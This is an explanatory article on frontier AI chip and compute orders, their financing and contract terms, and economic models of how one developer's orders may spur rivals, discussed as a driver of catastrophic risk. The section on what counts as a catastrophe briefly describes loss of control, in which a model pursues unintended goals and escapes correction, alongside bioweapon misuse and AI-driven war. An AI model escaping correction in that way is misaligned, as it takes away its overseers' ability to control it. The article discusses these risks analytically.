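# AI chip orders, racing between developers, and catastrophic risk

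## What a chip order is and how it could raise the risk of catastrophe

An AI chip order is a commitment to buy or rent the specialised processors used to train and run AI models. The largest orders come from frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train some of the most capable models, and from the cloud companies that rent computing capacity to these developers. Buyers now state the size of a single order in gigawatts of electrical power and its cost in tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Many people who study AI risk fear that each such order pushes competitors to move faster and spend less on safety, making a catastrophe more likely.

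### Accelerators and what they do

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that multiplies and adds large tables of numbers very fast by doing thousands of calculations at once. Running an AI model consists mostly of this arithmetic. A language model contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and a computer uses them to process the input each time it produces a fragment of text. Training repeats this process over an enormous amount of text and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators. Google and Amazon make their own, called the TPU and Trainium.

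One chip is far too slow to train a frontier model. *Methodology*, by the research group Epoch AI, measures data centers by how many Nvidia H100 chips would match their computing power. At its peak, an H100 performs about 2 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁵) low-precision operations a second. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take a single H100 about 1,600 years. A hundred thousand H100s would take about six days, and somewhat longer in practice because chips seldom run at their peak. The leading data centers of mid-2024 had roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the most powerful site of 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, at the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, and projected that the largest training run could use the equivalent of around 2.5 million within two years.

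All this capacity is usually called compute, which covers the chips and the buildings and electricity that keep them running. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing describes the company's models as dependent on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute".

### Four uses for the same chips

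A developer divides its compute among four kinds of work: training new models, running research experiments (smaller trials of new methods that may go into the next model), running models for customers (inference), and safety work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides safety work into testing, alignment (getting a model to aim at what its makers want) and interpretability (studying a model's inner workings).

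Economic models often merge training and experiments into a single category, capability research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, does so and writes the division as a simple constraint:

i + x + s = 1

Here i is the fraction of compute that serves customers, x is the fraction for capability research (the research share), and s is the fraction for safety. The fractions add up to one because all three uses draw on the same chips, so a developer that raises its research share has to take compute from customers or safety. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a developer at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute into research and 5 percent into safety, which leaves 45 percent for customers.

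The split between serving customers and research varies in practice. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research and development, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Neither figure separates out safety work. The size of an order therefore reveals little about its effect on risk. A company can buy chips to meet customer demand and later use some of them for training, or the reverse.

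### Why companies count in gigawatts

Electrical power has become the common unit for chip orders, partly because chips differ so much from one another. In October 2025 Anthropic announced an order for up to one million of Google's TPUs, which Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025) described as "well over a gigawatt". A gigawatt of Nvidia's newer GPUs contains perhaps a third as many chips, each of which is larger and uses more power. The two orders would draw similar amounts of power but have very different chip counts. Buyers also don't always know, years ahead, which generation of chip will fill a building, but they do know how much electricity the building can supply.

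Power is also hard to find. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts if they ran at once, close to the peak demand of New York State. That is about half of France's generating capacity and 90 percent of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and even within the United States it is easier to bring a gigawatt to a single site in some states than in others. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading machine of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts. According to the paper, industry could probably manage the chips and the hardware spending. Nine gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial facility uses.

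The number of chips a gigawatt can run depends on each chip's power rating and the power needed for everything around it. Introl's *Physical Infrastructure for 1200W GPUs* gives ratings of 1,200 to 1,400 watts for Nvidia's B200 and GB300 chips. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rating by 2.5 to cover the rest of the server, networking, cooling and losses in power distribution. Each chip then accounts for 3,000 to 3,500 watts, so one gigawatt runs between 286,000 and 333,000 chips. The newest generation, Vera Rubin, needs more power per chip. The manufacturer Foxconn expects a one-gigawatt data center to hold up to 3,557 Vera Rubin racks, at a total cost of up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. If each rack holds 72 GPUs, as in the previous generation, that comes to about 256,000 GPUs.

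The conversion is imprecise for two reasons. First, an announced gigawatt may refer to the whole facility or only to the computing equipment inside it (IT power), and facilities draw 1.2 to 1.4 times their IT power at peak. A gigawatt of IT power would run nearly 480,000 chips of 1,200 watts each. Second, chips do more computing per watt each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found an annual improvement of 1.34 times. At that rate, a gigawatt installed in 2028 would do about 1.8 times as much computing as one installed in 2026. By contrast, Epoch AI found that the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat over time. It uses a standard figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, about two thirds of it for servers and networks.

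### Purchases, leases, options and letters of intent

News reports use the word "deal" for contracts that bind the parties to very different degrees.

In a firm purchase, the buyer has to pay whether or not it needs the chips. Much of what Anthropic has pledged to cloud companies is firm, as Kahn reported, but its own customers can often cut their usage or leave at short notice. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it must grow its revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. A large, firm order therefore puts commercial pressure on the buyer, whatever its rivals do.

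A lease gives the developer the use of chips or buildings that someone else owns. Another company usually makes the purchase, borrowing against the developer's promise to pay. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by 30 June had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet started. Terms vary widely. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) lists a twenty-year lease of a site in Kentucky and a rental, which either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of xAI since February 2026.

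An option gives the buyer the right, but not the obligation, to take more capacity later. Headlines tend to include options in the total. The phrase "up to", as in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026), gives the maximum but not the amount the buyer has to take. A letter of intent is weaker still, because it records what two parties expect to sign and normally binds neither. Preliminary leases are almost as weak. Particle.news' *Anthropic Signs 12+ Preliminary U.S. Data‑Center Leases Totaling Over 1 GW* described more than a dozen of them in June 2026.

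Chips ordered for new capacity typically start running one to two years after the contract is signed, and sometimes later. Anthropic's TPU order of October 2025 was to bring capacity online during 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* reported that a further agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, in April 2026, covered capacity from 2027. Some of Anthropic's other contracts start only between 2028 and 2031. Construction accounts for most of the wait. The largest sites take a little under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, whereas Epoch AI assumes only about three months between the sale of a chip and its deployment. There is almost no wait when the chips are already running. The cancellable rental that the companies signed in May 2026 began delivering capacity in May and June,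 according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted in Willison (2026).

The delay matters for any argument about racing because competitors can react to an announcement within days, long before the chips have trained anything. They may also be reacting to an option that the buyer never exercises.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophe here means very large-scale harm from AI, such as mass death across many countries or people permanently losing the ability to steer their own future. It could happen in three main ways.

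The first danger is loss of control. A model may pursue goals its developers did not intend, and a more capable model is better able to escape correction. Gan's catastrophe probabilities cover only this danger.

People may also misuse a model that works exactly as designed. The standard worry is that AI could help a state or a small group invent new biological weapons. More careful alignment does not remove that danger by itself, because the harmful goal is the user's. Developers therefore try to block misuse with refusals, monitoring and limits on access.

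Conflict between states is the remaining route. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that competition between the United States and China could make war more likely. Faster automation of warfare leaves less time for decisions in a crisis, and a state that is losing ground may automate the launch of its nuclear weapons. Governments cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, so both sides may believe they would win. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage also has a reason to act first. Some analysts doubt this last point. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures would protect nuclear deterrents even against very advanced AI. They reply that a mistaken fear of a first strike can still make states quick to attack.

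### The chain from an order to a catastrophe

The claim that chip orders raise the risk of catastrophe joins four statements about cause and effect:

1. One company's or government's order leads its rivals to order more.
2. More chips make AI capability grow faster.
3. Competition lowers the safety effort of developers, meaning the time, staff and compute they spend on making models less likely to cause harm.
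4. Less safety effort at a higher level of capability makes a catastrophe more likely.

Each of these can be true while the others are false.

Rivals may well order more chips because they fear falling behind or want to secure supply before it runs out. They may also have planned the same orders anyway, to serve their own customers. If factories already sell every chip they can make, one company's order takes chips from another and doesn't increase the total until someone builds more factories.

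How much chips increase capability depends on how developers use them, since chips used to answer customers' questions are not being used to train the next model. Adding research compute also has diminishing returns. Gan assumes that four times the research compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability, although the pace also rises as AI models take over more of the research.

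On safety effort, Gan starts from the point that an early developer keeps the commercial gains, while a catastrophe would also harm its competitors and everyone else. The developer therefore bears only part of the risk that its speed adds, which is a reason to expect developers to move too fast. This does not show that safety work shrinks in absolute terms. If a developer doubles its compute and cuts the fraction spent on safety from 5 to 4 percent, it does 60 percent more safety computing than before, though its capability research may have grown by more.

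Whether that leaves the world safer depends on how capability and safety work both affect the danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) measures the danger by how far the most capable model exceeds a slowly rising safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions. Gan uses a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a probability of about 11 percent over a year. Part of the hazard comes from using a capable model, and part from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both parts. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Gan fitted that number to another group's worked example of how AI might develop, so it illustrates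 the mechanism without measuring it. If safety research were much less productive, cutting it would add little risk, and if advanced models were safe by default, cutting it would add almost none.

A chip order could also raise the risk without every step in this chain. If more chips bring each level of capability forward by a year, researchers have a year less to prepare for it, and the danger can rise even if competition doesn't reduce safety effort. A single developer with no rivals could produce the same result by ordering enough chips. The route through war requires even fewer steps. A government that sees a rival building data centers may fear a shift in the balance of power and act on that fear, whether or not the chips ever produce the advantage it expects.

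## How large the companies' orders are

Anthropic has signed contracts for about $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with payments running until 2045. The company gave this total on 10 November 2026 in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

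Anthropic's published total rose quickly during the autumn. In September, Reuters saw a confidential draft that put the spending at $518 billion or more over a decade, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. When the prospectus became public on 26 October, Forlini counted between $542 billion and $567 billion. A week later, the first amendment gave $895.4 billion. Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the October version left the totals in its table of obligations blank. The earlier and later figures therefore cover different sets of contracts, and the increase does not mean that Anthropic ordered another $300 billion of computing that week.

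Some contracts grew. Anthropic's minimum payment to Google rose from $111.1 billion in the September draft to about $114.5 billion in October and $121.3 billion in November. Its minimum payment to Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion in the draft to $44.9 billion in the October filing.

Most of the money is due years from now. Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and about half of the total by the end of 2030. Even on this schedule, its spending has to rise steeply. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of about $39 billion a year, and the scheduled payments average about $106 billion a year from then until the end of 2030.

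### How much of Anthropic's total is firm

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses their capacity. Under the Google and Amazon contracts, Anthropic must pay the difference if it uses less than it committed to. For example, if it had used $100 billion of Google's services by July 2033, it would still owe the remaining $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments. Under the Microsoft contract, Anthropic has the additional right to cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

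Other contracts are less binding. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the November total depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate. Some suppliers still have to raise money, secure a site or obtain regulatory approval. That leaves about $682 billion, roughly three quarters of the total, without such terms. The proportion was similar in the September draft, where about 80 percent of the smaller total was either impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use.

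The total also excludes agreements with no fixed price, under which Anthropic expects to pay a further $150 billion to $175 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That includes an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for Google TPUs to be delivered between 2028 and 2031.

Anthropic can pay its commitments for at least the next year. By Sean's count, it had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September, about twice what falls due in twelve months. After that, it needs its revenue to keep growing. Third-quarter revenue rose 47 percent from the previous quarter, to $17 billion, but compute costs rose 77 percent, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo,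 2026) links the loss to extra capacity that the company rented at short notice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

An order's dollar value is a poor guide to how many gigawatts it will provide. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). At Epoch AI's standard figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, building and equipping 5 gigawatts would cost $190 billion, excluding electricity. Amazon's own chips may be cheaper than that figure assumes, but the gap is wide. Anthropic will therefore either pay Amazon much more than $100 billion or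 take much less than 5 gigawatts.

### OpenAI's campus in Ohio

The largest single site in any of these deals is the PORTS-Pike campus in southern Ohio, where OpenAI signed a lease in August 2026 for about 8 gigawatts of IT power. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will build and own the campus, which needs 10 gigawatts in total. Kirkland & Ellis, SB Energy's law firm, gives the lease term as twenty years in *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gives ten years, but the law firm's figure is more reliable.

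OpenAI pays for the campus only as finished capacity becomes available, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*. The first 800 megawatts, a tenth of the full 8 gigawatts, should come online by 2028, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). OpenAI (2026) expects construction to continue through 2032. At Epoch AI's standard cost, the full 8 gigawatts would take about $304 billion to build and equip.

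OpenAI's other large plan, Stargate, is priced at $500 billion, which Reuters described as comparable in scale to Anthropic's September total. The comparison is loose because OpenAI expects to share Stargate's cost with SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the investment firm MGX, while Anthropic's figure covers only its own obligations.

The main contracts compare as follows:

| Buyer | Supplier | Size | Dates and terms | Source |
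|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033; Anthropic pays any shortfall | Sean |
| Anthropic | Google and others (TPUs) | $125–150 billion, estimated | Delivery 2028 to 2031; price depends on delivery and use | Zinner |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110 billion; up to 5 GW | May 2026 to April 2036; Anthropic pays any shortfall | Sean, Axios |
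| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033; Anthropic can cancel undelivered capacity | Sean |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029; either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Zinner |
| Anthropic | Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161.2 billion in the September draft | Neither side can cancel unless the other defaults | KSL |
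| Anthropic | AMD | Above $20 billion, expected | AMD also agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock | KSL |
| OpenAI | SB Energy, with Nvidia chips | About 8 GW of IT power | 20-year lease; first capacity by 2028 | Kirkland & Ellis, Bloomberg |

The rows should not be added together. They mix minimum payments with maximum ones, and firm contracts with contracts that either side can end.

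### How suppliers finance their customers

Few lenders would advance tens of billions of dollars based on a young developer's promise to keep paying for decades. So chip makers and cloud companies have begun to use their own money and credit to back their customers' orders.

For the Ohio campus, for example, Nvidia has promised up to $105 billion but does not expect to spend it, although Bloomberg's report used the word "spend". Dina (2026) explains in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that Nvidia is guaranteeing the value of the finished buildings. The guarantee matters only if OpenAI defaults on its lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must then look for a new tenant at the same rent and, if it finds none, try to sell. If the guaranteed value were $80 billion and the best offer $60 billion, Nvidia would pay the $20 billion difference, and OpenAI would owe Nvidia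 that amount.

The guarantee would protect lenders least if demand for AI computing collapsed, which is when they would need it most. A collapse could bankrupt the tenant, reduce the value of the building and cut Nvidia's chip sales at the same time, and an insolvent OpenAI could hardly repay Nvidia. The guarantee is also far larger than Nvidia's earlier ones. *Nvidia weighs $250 billion guarantee* (James, 2026) reports that until July 2026, the lease guarantees Nvidia had disclosed for its partners totaled $3.5 billion.

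In return, Nvidia becomes the campus's exclusive supplier of AI computing equipment, so OpenAI cannot fill the guaranteed buildings with chips from AMD or Google. Nvidia will also invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. The guarantee covers land, power and the building shell, but not the cost of the chips.

Anthropic's suppliers lend to it and buy its shares. According to Zinner, Google bought about $10 billion of stock under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more. Anthropic can draw the additional money if it meets revenue targets and certain conditions in its compute contracts. Amazon bought about $5 billion of stock and offered up to $15 billion more, available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs, offered up to $42 billion of financing, which Anthropic can use to pay rent on equipment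 it leases from Broadcom.

Critics call such arrangements circular, because a supplier's money returns to it as revenue and makes demand look stronger than it is. But even if Anthropic drew everything on offer, Google's investment would equal only about 25 percent of its minimum cloud revenue from Anthropic, and Amazon's about 18 percent. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers and other investors. The suppliers' money still lets a developer order more than it otherwise could, and Amazon's milestones tie its investment directly to new capacity.

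Another method keeps the chips off the developer's books. Investors set up a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, which borrows money, buys chips and leases them to the developer. One such vehicle bought Google TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, finding lenders for a deal of about this size. The chips serve as collateral, like a house with a mortgage, because the vehicle could lease or sell them to others if Anthropic stopped paying.

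Chips are worse collateral than houses because each new generation lowers the value of the last. Broadcom has therefore guaranteed $29 billion of the vehicle's debt. Lenders holding that part rely mainly on Broadcom's credit, and only those holding the remaining $6 billion depend on Anthropic's rent and the resale price of used TPUs.

### Renting from a rival

In May 2026 Anthropic began renting chips from SpaceX, which owns xAI and so competes with Anthropic in building frontier models. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares how the two companies described the deal to the SEC. The deal began with one data center in Memphis, Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of capacity. By June it covered about 325,000 GPUs at two sites, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That is about $3,850 a month per GPU, or a little over $5 an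 hour.

The companies have since enlarged the deal. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, and up to $120.5 billion in total. If the price per GPU has not changed, the monthly payment would rent roughly 800,000 GPUs.

Little of the $120.5 billion is firmly committed. Either company can give ninety days' notice to end one agreement from January 2027 and the other from March 2027. If one of them gave notice on both as early as possible, both agreements would be over by the end of May. Anthropic would then have paid at most about $19 billion from December onwards, less than a sixth of that total.

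The short notice suits the seller, SpaceX, which can take the chips back within months if xAI needs them, whereas Amazon has to supply Anthropic for ten years. Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other customers for the capacity, given the shortage, or use it for its own models.

SpaceX rented hundreds of thousands of GPUs to a competitor, which a developer that cared only about winning a race would not do. It evidently preferred the income, at least for 2026. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or about $5 billion. The original rental also didn't add to the world's supply of chips, because it moved existing ones from a company that could spare them to one that was short. The longer-term effect is harder to judge, because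 SpaceX can spend the rent on more chips and cancel the agreements once it wants the old ones back.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply Anthropic's computing, own its shares and buy its models, but they also develop models of their own. Forlini reported that Anthropic warned investors these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its plans from what it orders. Anthropic has responded with a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which partners build data centers for its use alone. It has agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent under this programme, on five-year leases.

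### The companies that buy chips to rent out

Google, Amazon and Microsoft are among the largest buyers of AI chips, and they buy partly to serve customers such as Anthropic. When Anthropic orders capacity from Amazon and Amazon orders chips to provide it, the press reports two large deals for one set of chips. Adding developers' commitments to cloud companies' spending therefore overstates how many chips manufacturers will make.

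Amazon's accounts show the scale of this overlap. At the end of September 2026, customers had promised its cloud division about $578 billion of future spending. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment made up 19 percent of that. Amazon had in turn signed $165 billion of leases that had not yet started. Microsoft buys some GPUs and rents others from smaller companies, then rents capacity to Anthropic, so the same GPU could appear in three companies' contracts.

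In October 2026, Meta sought up to $95 billion from a share sale to finance its own AI expansion, Radar Digital reported. xAI is now more prominent in these deals for renting out computing capacity than for buying.

Public records do not fully establish which companies hold which commitments. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) checked Anthropic's prospectus against the 2026 filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides named only four of eighteen business relationships: those with Amazon, Broadcom, the data center company Nscale and SpaceX. The internet company Akamai disclosed a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic that the prospectus does not mention by name. Press reports can also be hard to match to contracts. One put Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at $200 billion over five years, while the October prospectus gave a minimum of $114.5 billion over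 slightly more than seven years. Zinner could not establish whether the two figures describe the same agreements.

### Announced capacity and running chips

Chip sales are a firmer measure than announcements. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need 30 gigawatts. The announced Ohio campus alone would need 10 gigawatts, a third as much. But its construction is spread out until 2032, by which time many of the chips in the 2025 total will be obsolete.

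Several deals have changed between the first reports and the signed contract, or after signing. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Nvidia was discussing a $250 billion guarantee for the Ohio campus, together with $350 billion of financing for the chips. Three weeks later, Nvidia signed a $105 billion guarantee covering the first 4.25 gigawatts of IT power, with an option on the other 3.75. The signed guarantee also protects less than the July plan did, because it backs the value of the buildings and not OpenAI's rent. OpenAI's lease did not shrink, so the second half of the campus still needs a backer, either Nvidia through its option or someone else.

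In October 2026 Microsoft told investors that some of the GPUs it rents from other companies would arrive later than planned. Anthropic's contract with Microsoft began the following month. Anthropic warned that some suppliers depend on borrowed money to buy chips and build sites, and that if credit became scarce or expensive, they might deliver less capacity, deliver it late or not deliver it at all.

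Other orders have grown. Anthropic's maximum payment to SpaceX was about $46 billion in June, $84.5 billion in the September draft and $120.5 billion in October. Many of these chips were already running in Memphis. The orders that most increase a developer's computing power within a year can therefore be short rentals of existing machines, while the largest announcements are for buildings that will not be finished until the 2030s.

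## Why one order leads rivals to order more

Developers order years ahead partly because much of what a data center needs is scarce, and if a company waits, a competitor may buy it first. A large order can also tempt other buyers to exaggerate their needs, and it can make a cautious executive look timid. Some orders may instead persuade a rival to give up. Or companies may hardly react to one another, and order at the same time because all their customers want more AI.

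### Scarce parts and long queues

Manufacturers make an accelerator by mounting a processor and stacks of very fast memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. The finished chip goes into a data centre, which needs transformers, cables and electricity. A shortage at any of these stages holds up the rest. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, each level of this supply chain often has only a few suppliers, and demand often exceeds what they can produce.

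When a supplier has sold its output for the next two years, each new order delays delivery to later buyers. A developer that planned to order generators in 2027 for use in 2029 may have to order them in 2026 instead. It then has to guess its needs a year further ahead, and it has a reason to order extra because it cannot quickly buy more if it guesses too low.

Anthropic's purchase of gas generators in September 2026 is a good example. According to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*, a power supplier in San Antonio, Texas, OnePWR Solutions, had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, but instead took over the orders and the installation work for $3.4 billion. The generators can produce 1.7 gigawatts and should become available within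 two years, according to Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*.

The price is $2 billion per gigawatt, about a twentieth of the $38 billion that Epoch AI uses as the cost of building and equipping a gigawatt of IT power. A developer that puts off buying generators may end up with tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips and no way to run them. Securing the generators early therefore makes sense, even at a high price.

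Anthropic took over existing orders, so it didn't have to wait for Caterpillar to schedule a large new one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. The six-year wait in that headline may be longer than most buyers face. In August 2026 Caterpillar's chief executive, Joe Creed, told investors that some power customers were placing orders as far out as 2030, according to Caterpillar's *2Q 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He expected to deliver 59 percent of the company's $72 billion backlog within twelve months, although the backlog also includes construction and mining machines.

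OnePWR's orders were already in Caterpillar's queue, so Anthropic's deal did not lengthen it. But if OnePWR had failed to find the money, Caterpillar could have offered those generators to the next buyers in line, who now have to wait. The deal also showed that a place in the queue has resale value, which gives companies a reason to reserve equipment before they have a definite use for it.

Queues get shorter when suppliers expand, as Caterpillar is doing. It is restarting production of a 10-megawatt gas engine it discontinued in 2022, which will add about 1.5 gigawatts of capacity, nearly as much as Anthropic's whole purchase. It also plans to raise its turbine capacity to 2.5 times the 2024 level, and it converted a Kansas factory to do so in under a year. Other shortages may last longer. Hong quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that data centers will increasingly compete for the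 same natural gas and pipeline capacity.

If suppliers respond to scarcity by raising prices rather than making buyers wait, a large order makes chips and generators more expensive for everyone else, and some rivals will buy less.

### Ordering more than one needs

A buyer that expects a shortage can order more than it needs, in the hope that a partial delivery will be enough. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, call this the rationing game. They argue that fully rational buyers could produce the wild swings in orders that an earlier experimental study had attributed to buyers' poor judgment.

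Suppose a supplier can make 100 units and two buyers need 60 each. The supplier divides the units in proportion to the orders, so each buyer receives:

units received = 100 × own order ÷ total orders

| A orders | B orders | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| 135 | 90 | 60 | 40 |

If both buyers order only what they need, each falls 10 units short. Buyer A can get everything it needs by ordering 90, but this leaves B with only 40. B would naturally order 90 too, which puts both back at 50. A could then order 135, and B could answer with more than 200. Each buyer wants to order one and a half times as much as the other, so the escalation has no natural end.

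*An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) shows that this kind of game may have no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the two buyers order, at least one would gain by changing its order. A buyer can then justify an order of any size above its real needs.

The supplier also overestimates the shortage. When each buyer orders 90 units, the supplier sees demand for 180 and a shortage of 80, but the real shortage is 20.

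Buyers were ordering more than they needed to offset shortages long before anyone described the practice mathematically. *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply* quotes a 1924 account by a writer named Mitchell. Manufacturers were filling only 80 percent of each order, so shopkeepers who wanted 90 units the next season ordered 100. At that rate they would have received only 80, and would have needed to order about 113 to get 90.

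Exaggerated orders matter for AI risk only if suppliers respond by making more chips. In an experiment described in *Supplier Capacity Decisions Under Retailer Competition and Delays*, participants playing a supplier built too much capacity in response to inflated orders. They performed especially badly when capacity took a long time to build and customers competed aggressively for it, both of which are true of AI chips.

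A supplier may not want honest orders. In *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, Cachon and Lariviere show that a supplier may build more capacity under an allocation rule that encourages customers to exaggerate their orders than under one that rewards honesty. Its capacity will still look too small next to the inflated orders. Switching to the rule that rewards honesty can reduce profits for the supplier and even for its customers.

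The chip industry had a similar shortage in 1995, when Intel and AMD had to ration microprocessors. Goncalves (2002) cites this example in *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?* and notes that shortages can leave an industry with too many factories and too much stock.

The simplest protection against exaggeration is to make buyers pay for what they order. If the supplier in the example unexpectedly produced 180 units, each buyer would receive 90 and have to pay for 30 it did not need. Anthropic runs this risk because it has committed to minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Options and letters of intent carry little or no such penalty, so they are the most likely to contain inflated numbers.

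Dividing the chips differently would also help. Under uniform allocation, a supplier offers each buyer an equal share and gives whatever one buyer does not want to the others. Both buyers in the example would get 50 units whether they ordered 60 or 600. Lariviere and Cachon prove that under this rule buyers order the amount they actually want.

Car makers have often used another rule, called turn-and-earn, which gives the most cars to the dealers that sold the most in the past. Lariviere and Cachon, in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales*, point out that dealers then compete for cars even if they never compete for customers. If AI chip makers likewise favor their biggest past customers, a developer has a reason to keep buying just to protect its future supply, and a company that rents chips to hospitals could end up competing for chips with one that trains chatbots.

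Chip makers do not publish how they divide scarce supply, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the current demand is exaggerated. The clearest sign of over-ordering would be buyers cancelling orders, where their contracts allow it, once supply catches up.

### Orders meant to deter rivals

To discourage competitors, a company might also order more than it currently needs. In 1977 the economist Michael Spence argued that an established company could keep newcomers out by building spare capacity, because newcomers would fear a flood of cheap output. In 1980 Avinash Dixit added that the threat works only if the company would want to use the capacity once a newcomer had arrived. Buying the capacity in advance makes this more likely, because the money is already spent and each extra unit then costs little to produce.

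Suppose two developers sell the same AI service. The price is $100 minus $1 for every unit they sell between them. Each unit costs $30 in chips and $10 to run. If the developers order chips at the same time, each does best by ordering enough for 20 units. The price is then $60, and each makes a profit of $400.

If one developer orders first, its best choice is to buy enough chips for 30 units. Once it has paid for them, it would lose money by leaving them idle, and its rival knows this. The rival therefore orders only enough for 15 units. The price falls to $55, the first developer earns $450, and the rival earns $225.

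So the larger order makes the rival order less, the opposite of what people who fear a chip race expect. The total still rises, from 40 units to 45, because the first developer adds more than the rival cuts. But suppose that competing at all requires a model that costs $300 to train. After paying for it, the rival would have made $100 if both had ordered at the same time, but would lose $75 against the larger order. It therefore stays out, and the total falls to the first developer's 30 units.

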